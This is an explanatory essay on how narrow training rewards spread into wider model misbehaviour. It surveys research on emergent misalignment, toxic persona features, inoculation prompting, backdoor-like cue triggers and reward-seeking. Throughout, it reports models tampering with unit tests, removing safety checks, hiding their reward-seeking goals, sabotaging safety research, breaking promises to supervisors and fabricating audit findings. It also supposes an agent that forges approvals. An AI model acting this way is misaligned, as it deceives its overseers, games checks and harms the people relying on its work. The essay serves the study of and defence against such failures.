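The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* points to a deeper problem in how companies train models. The essay *The goblins are the paperclips* makes the fullest case for this view. Its title refers to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything available into them. The essay argues that training on a narrow reward produced an unintended shortcut, which then spread to places where the reward didn't apply. This requires only shared weights, not great intelligence, and the essay doesn't claim that ChatGPT had goals like the machine's.

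The essay also argues that people noticed the problem only because it showed up as one conspicuous noun. A reward could just as easily make a model call tools more often, prefer certain formats or become overconfident, and a text search wouldn't find any of those. The essay concludes that such leaks are probably much more common than the ones people notice, which is a reasonable guess. Even though the word was easy to search for, OpenAI took about four months from its first counts to trace the habit to the reward, and by then another model was in training.

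The essay overstates its case when it says the fix was to ask the model nicely. That describes the Codex instruction but leaves out the changes to the reward and the data. The essay also calls the episode the cleanest evidence available for this kind of leakage, but OpenAI had no control run, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments are much better controlled.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied side effects like these in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained or prompted three models to show more of one trait at a time, out of 24, and measured changes in the other 23. They used system prompts, examples in the prompt, SFT, and GRPO with a judge's score as the reward. Over 237 runs, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the target trait. This figure ignores the direction of each change and includes drift that occurred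 regardless of the target, so not all of it is spillover from the target.

SFT and GRPO also produced rather different side effects, with a correlation of only 0.42. If this holds for styles as well as traits, a company can't assume that a convention it taught safely by SFT will have the same side effects when taught with a reward.

The side effects of SFT were hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment, made forecasts that correlated with them at about 0.35 at best, and the models did slightly worse when asked about themselves. This supports the critics' claim that training is poorly understood, at least in the sense that nobody can yet reliably predict its side effects by reasoning.

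Small trials predicted side effects better. Side effects in other models predicted those in a new model with a correlation of 0.71 for SFT and 0.63 for GRPO. The side effects of asking for the trait in a system prompt, without training, had a correlation of 0.52 with those of GRPO on the same model. Before rewarding a house style, a company could therefore put the style in a prompt and compare the answers with ordinary ones to see what else changes. In ChatGPT's case, comparing word counts might have revealed the increase in mentions of goblins.

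## Flawed graders and wider misbehaviour

ChatGPT's goblins were mostly harmless, but a flawed grader can also reward misconduct. Suppose the drug company trains an agent to release batches, which requires a manager's approval, but the grader checks only that the "approved by" field isn't empty. An agent that enters the manager's name without getting approval receives full reward, so training makes it more likely to forge approvals. In several experiments, models that learned one narrow kind of misconduct also behaved worse in situations unrelated to their training.

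### From insecure code to malicious advice

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. When the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, training on the same code didn't seem to have this effect. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

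*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, tested whether a reward alone could do the same. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. They trained some models with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and others with a grader that rewarded accurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became increasingly misaligned, meaning they showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

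A grader's score carries far too little information to describe a malicious character from scratch. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the model already had some representation of such a character, and that the reward only had to bring it out. The same limit makes it hard to use reward to teach QRL (quarantine release log), which the model has never read about. It doesn't protect against bringing out a malicious character, because the model has already read about many villains.

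### A coding grader that missed the cheating

The advice grader was deliberately perverse. Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic flaw, in the grader used to train a model from the o3-mini family to solve programming problems. The grader relied on unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, but didn't detect when the model had altered them. If the model tampered with the tests and passed, it would score higher than if it made an honest attempt and failed, so training reinforced tampering. By the end, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained on the same kind of problems with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat.

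Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they differed on tests of deception. As training with the weak grader went on, the model more often gave confident answers to questions that required a tool it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective. With the strict grader, the false confidence became less common. But the cheating model did not invent more facts about events after its training data ended.

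Pretending to have an answer is fairly close to pretending to have passed a test, so this generalisation is narrower than the one from insecure code to malicious advice. Still, anyone who ran only the main test would have concluded that the cheating had no side effects.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported more serious consequences in a model that had learned to cheat in realistic coding environments. Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, described some of them in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. When a user asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted as much reward as possible, then replied that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Evans says nobody understands well how the effect changes with a model's size, but larger models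 don't seem immune and can do more practical damage.

### The character a reward implies

The leading explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers, and post-training teaches it to write as a helpful assistant. If forged approvals then earn a reward, training makes forgery more likely, and one way it can do this is by making the assistant a more dishonest character in general.

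As Evans points out, a network could instead learn to be malicious in Python and honest everywhere else. But such a person would be very odd, and pretraining text contains far more people who are simply bad. A rough version of this argument treats each rewarded act $a$ as evidence about the assistant's character:

$$\frac{P(\text{dishonest} \mid a)}{P(\text{honest} \mid a)} = \frac{P(\text{dishonest})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(a \mid \text{dishonest})}{P(a \mid \text{honest})}.$$

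If a dishonest assistant would forge an approval 50 times as often as an honest one, two forged approvals, treated as independent, would raise the odds that an assistant is dishonest from 1:1,000 to 2.5:1. Training doesn't literally follow this formula, but how much more often a dishonest assistant would do something than an honest one is a useful guide to which rewards are risky.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (here, 2.1 million), to find features that became more active after training on bad answers. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responded mostly to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing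 it in misaligned versions reduced their misbehaviour.

Those versions of GPT-4o had been through SFT. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from o3-mini's written reasoning, which sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy persona". That fits the explanation, but a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced its answer.

Later work supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, and the web documents most closely linked to these features contained stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona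 before training any misaligned model, which makes the persona more likely to be a cause of the misbehaviour than a by-product.

### Inoculation prompting

If the trouble comes from what a rewarded act implies, a developer can try to change what it implies. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. An honest assistant would also exploit a weak test if it had permission, so the last factor in the formula falls towards 1.

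In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method on a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Without that instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the model's general behaviour needs to change less during training. In SFT, the push on a token's raw score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a Spanish opening has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction makes the push about 20 times weaker.

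The method also reduced misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" came before every training example, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code or cheat on tests, but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The meaning of the instruction mattered, because a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code gave no protection.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic found inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its production reinforcement learning. But the method doesn't stop the cheating itself. The drug company's agent would still forge approvals, so the company should fix the grader first.

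### Repairs that leave a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. All three worked well on ordinary test questions, but the misalignment often came back when a question resembled the training data.

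In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were seafood dishes with a harmful ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The normal recipes are evidence against an assistant that is malicious everywhere, but they are consistent with one that is malicious only when the topic is fish.

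The next table gives the share of misaligned answers in three other experiments. The cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string in the first two rows, and a mention of preparing class materials in the third.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
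| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues reported that 35 small training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. The second row suggests that this kind of repair removes most of it, though an ordinary test may miss what remains. Mixing in harmless data looks much worse, because the model seemed safe while more than a fifth of its answers to the cued questions were misaligned.

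After inoculation, instructions similar to the original one could also bring back the unwanted behaviour, sometimes even when they meant the opposite. Inoculation may therefore work partly by tying the behaviour to a particular prompt, as *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warned.

When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself under the inoculation instruction, similar and opposite instructions no longer caused misalignment. The exact instruction still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. These tests used SFT, so they provide only indirect evidence about inoculation in reinforcement learning.

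OpenAI screened its customers' fine-tuned models for harmful content. A screen like that would find this kind of problem only if some of its prompts resembled the customer's training data.

### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

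The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by giving models false beliefs:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents saying that the grader prefers one behaviour and that users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each behaviour appeared when the grader supposedly preferred it.

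They tested this on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a particular authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a large training run for OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then break the promise to finish the job. The table shows how often it did so.

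| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was therefore honest when it believed honesty earned reward and mostly dishonest otherwise. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

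The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between users, developers and the law changed much less. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets.

Learning to reward-hack seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. On one coding-style choice, the average shift was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

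Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. The o3 run may have differed in length, tasks or the model's ability to reason about graders.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

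A trick such as editing a unit test works only in some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can help in nearly all of them. Suppose training reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times. If every task is the same, one trick can receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If there are 100 kinds of task that each need a different trick, each trick receives about 10, but a habit of thinking about the grader could still receive all 1,000. That habit can then become more common than any of the tricks, even if it started out much rarer.

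*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it dominates, but enough variety can always make it dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

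If training on varied tasks does favour reward-seeking, a company that trains on a single workflow runs less risk of general reward-seeking than a developer that trains on thousands of tasks. The model could still learn a trick that works in that workflow, and the trick could imply a dishonest character.

### What carries over to a company's own training

Rewarding the right expansion of QRL should barely change the model's character. An honest assistant and a dishonest one would both say "quarantine release log", so the last factor in the formula is about 1. Rewarding an outdated expansion probably carries little risk to the model's character either, since a model that has never seen the term can't recognise the answer as false. Rewarding a false answer about something the model already knows is riskier because it looks like lying. The company could reduce that risk by stating in the prompt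 that the question is about its own usage. These points follow from the proposed mechanism, but the experiments described here didn't test them on glossaries.

Harmless-looking examples can imply a character. Tan and colleagues found some emergent misalignment after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, but none after training it on popular tastes. In another experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues revisited, the training data included 90 innocent answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model sometimes identified itself as Hitler when a prompt used the same formatting as those answers. A detailed brand personality might also imply a character, though a date format doesn't.

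Ordinary mistakes in staff-written examples seem less worrying than deliberately bad answers. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed mathematics and code written by people, the toxic persona feature was not very active.

Workflow graders are the bigger concern, because they can reward an agent for claiming work it hasn't done. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) describe a custom run that trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Under the first two rewards, it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared pairs of investigations was harder to exploit, and including models with no hidden behaviours kept false alarms low. A company could have the same problem if it rewarded a compliance agent for every violation it reported.

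The evidence that this kind of cheating spreads comes mainly from large developers, in Anthropic's production environments and OpenAI's programming tasks. The o3 results also come from a large run. Small runs can cause emergent misalignment too, since about 6,000 SFT examples were enough and several of the experiments used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. But the researchers in those experiments chose the bad examples on purpose. Wang and colleagues' advice experiments are the closest to a company's reinforcement learning, with a narrow task and a language model as the grader, but the researchers deliberately had that grader reward bad answers. It is plausible that an accidental flaw in the workflow grader of a company's small training run would affect the model's unrelated behaviour, but none of these experiments measured this.

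Højmark and colleagues' work also suggests a risk in mid-training. They changed how o3 behaved by training it on documents about what its grader rewards. A company's documents may contain similar material, such as a rule that managers judge support staff by how many tickets they close. A model inclined to follow its grader might adopt that target and close tickets without solving the customer's problem.

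General safety questions are unlikely to reveal such habits. The drug company could instead give its agent a batch to release while the manager is away, and check whether the agent reports the missing approval or fills in the name.
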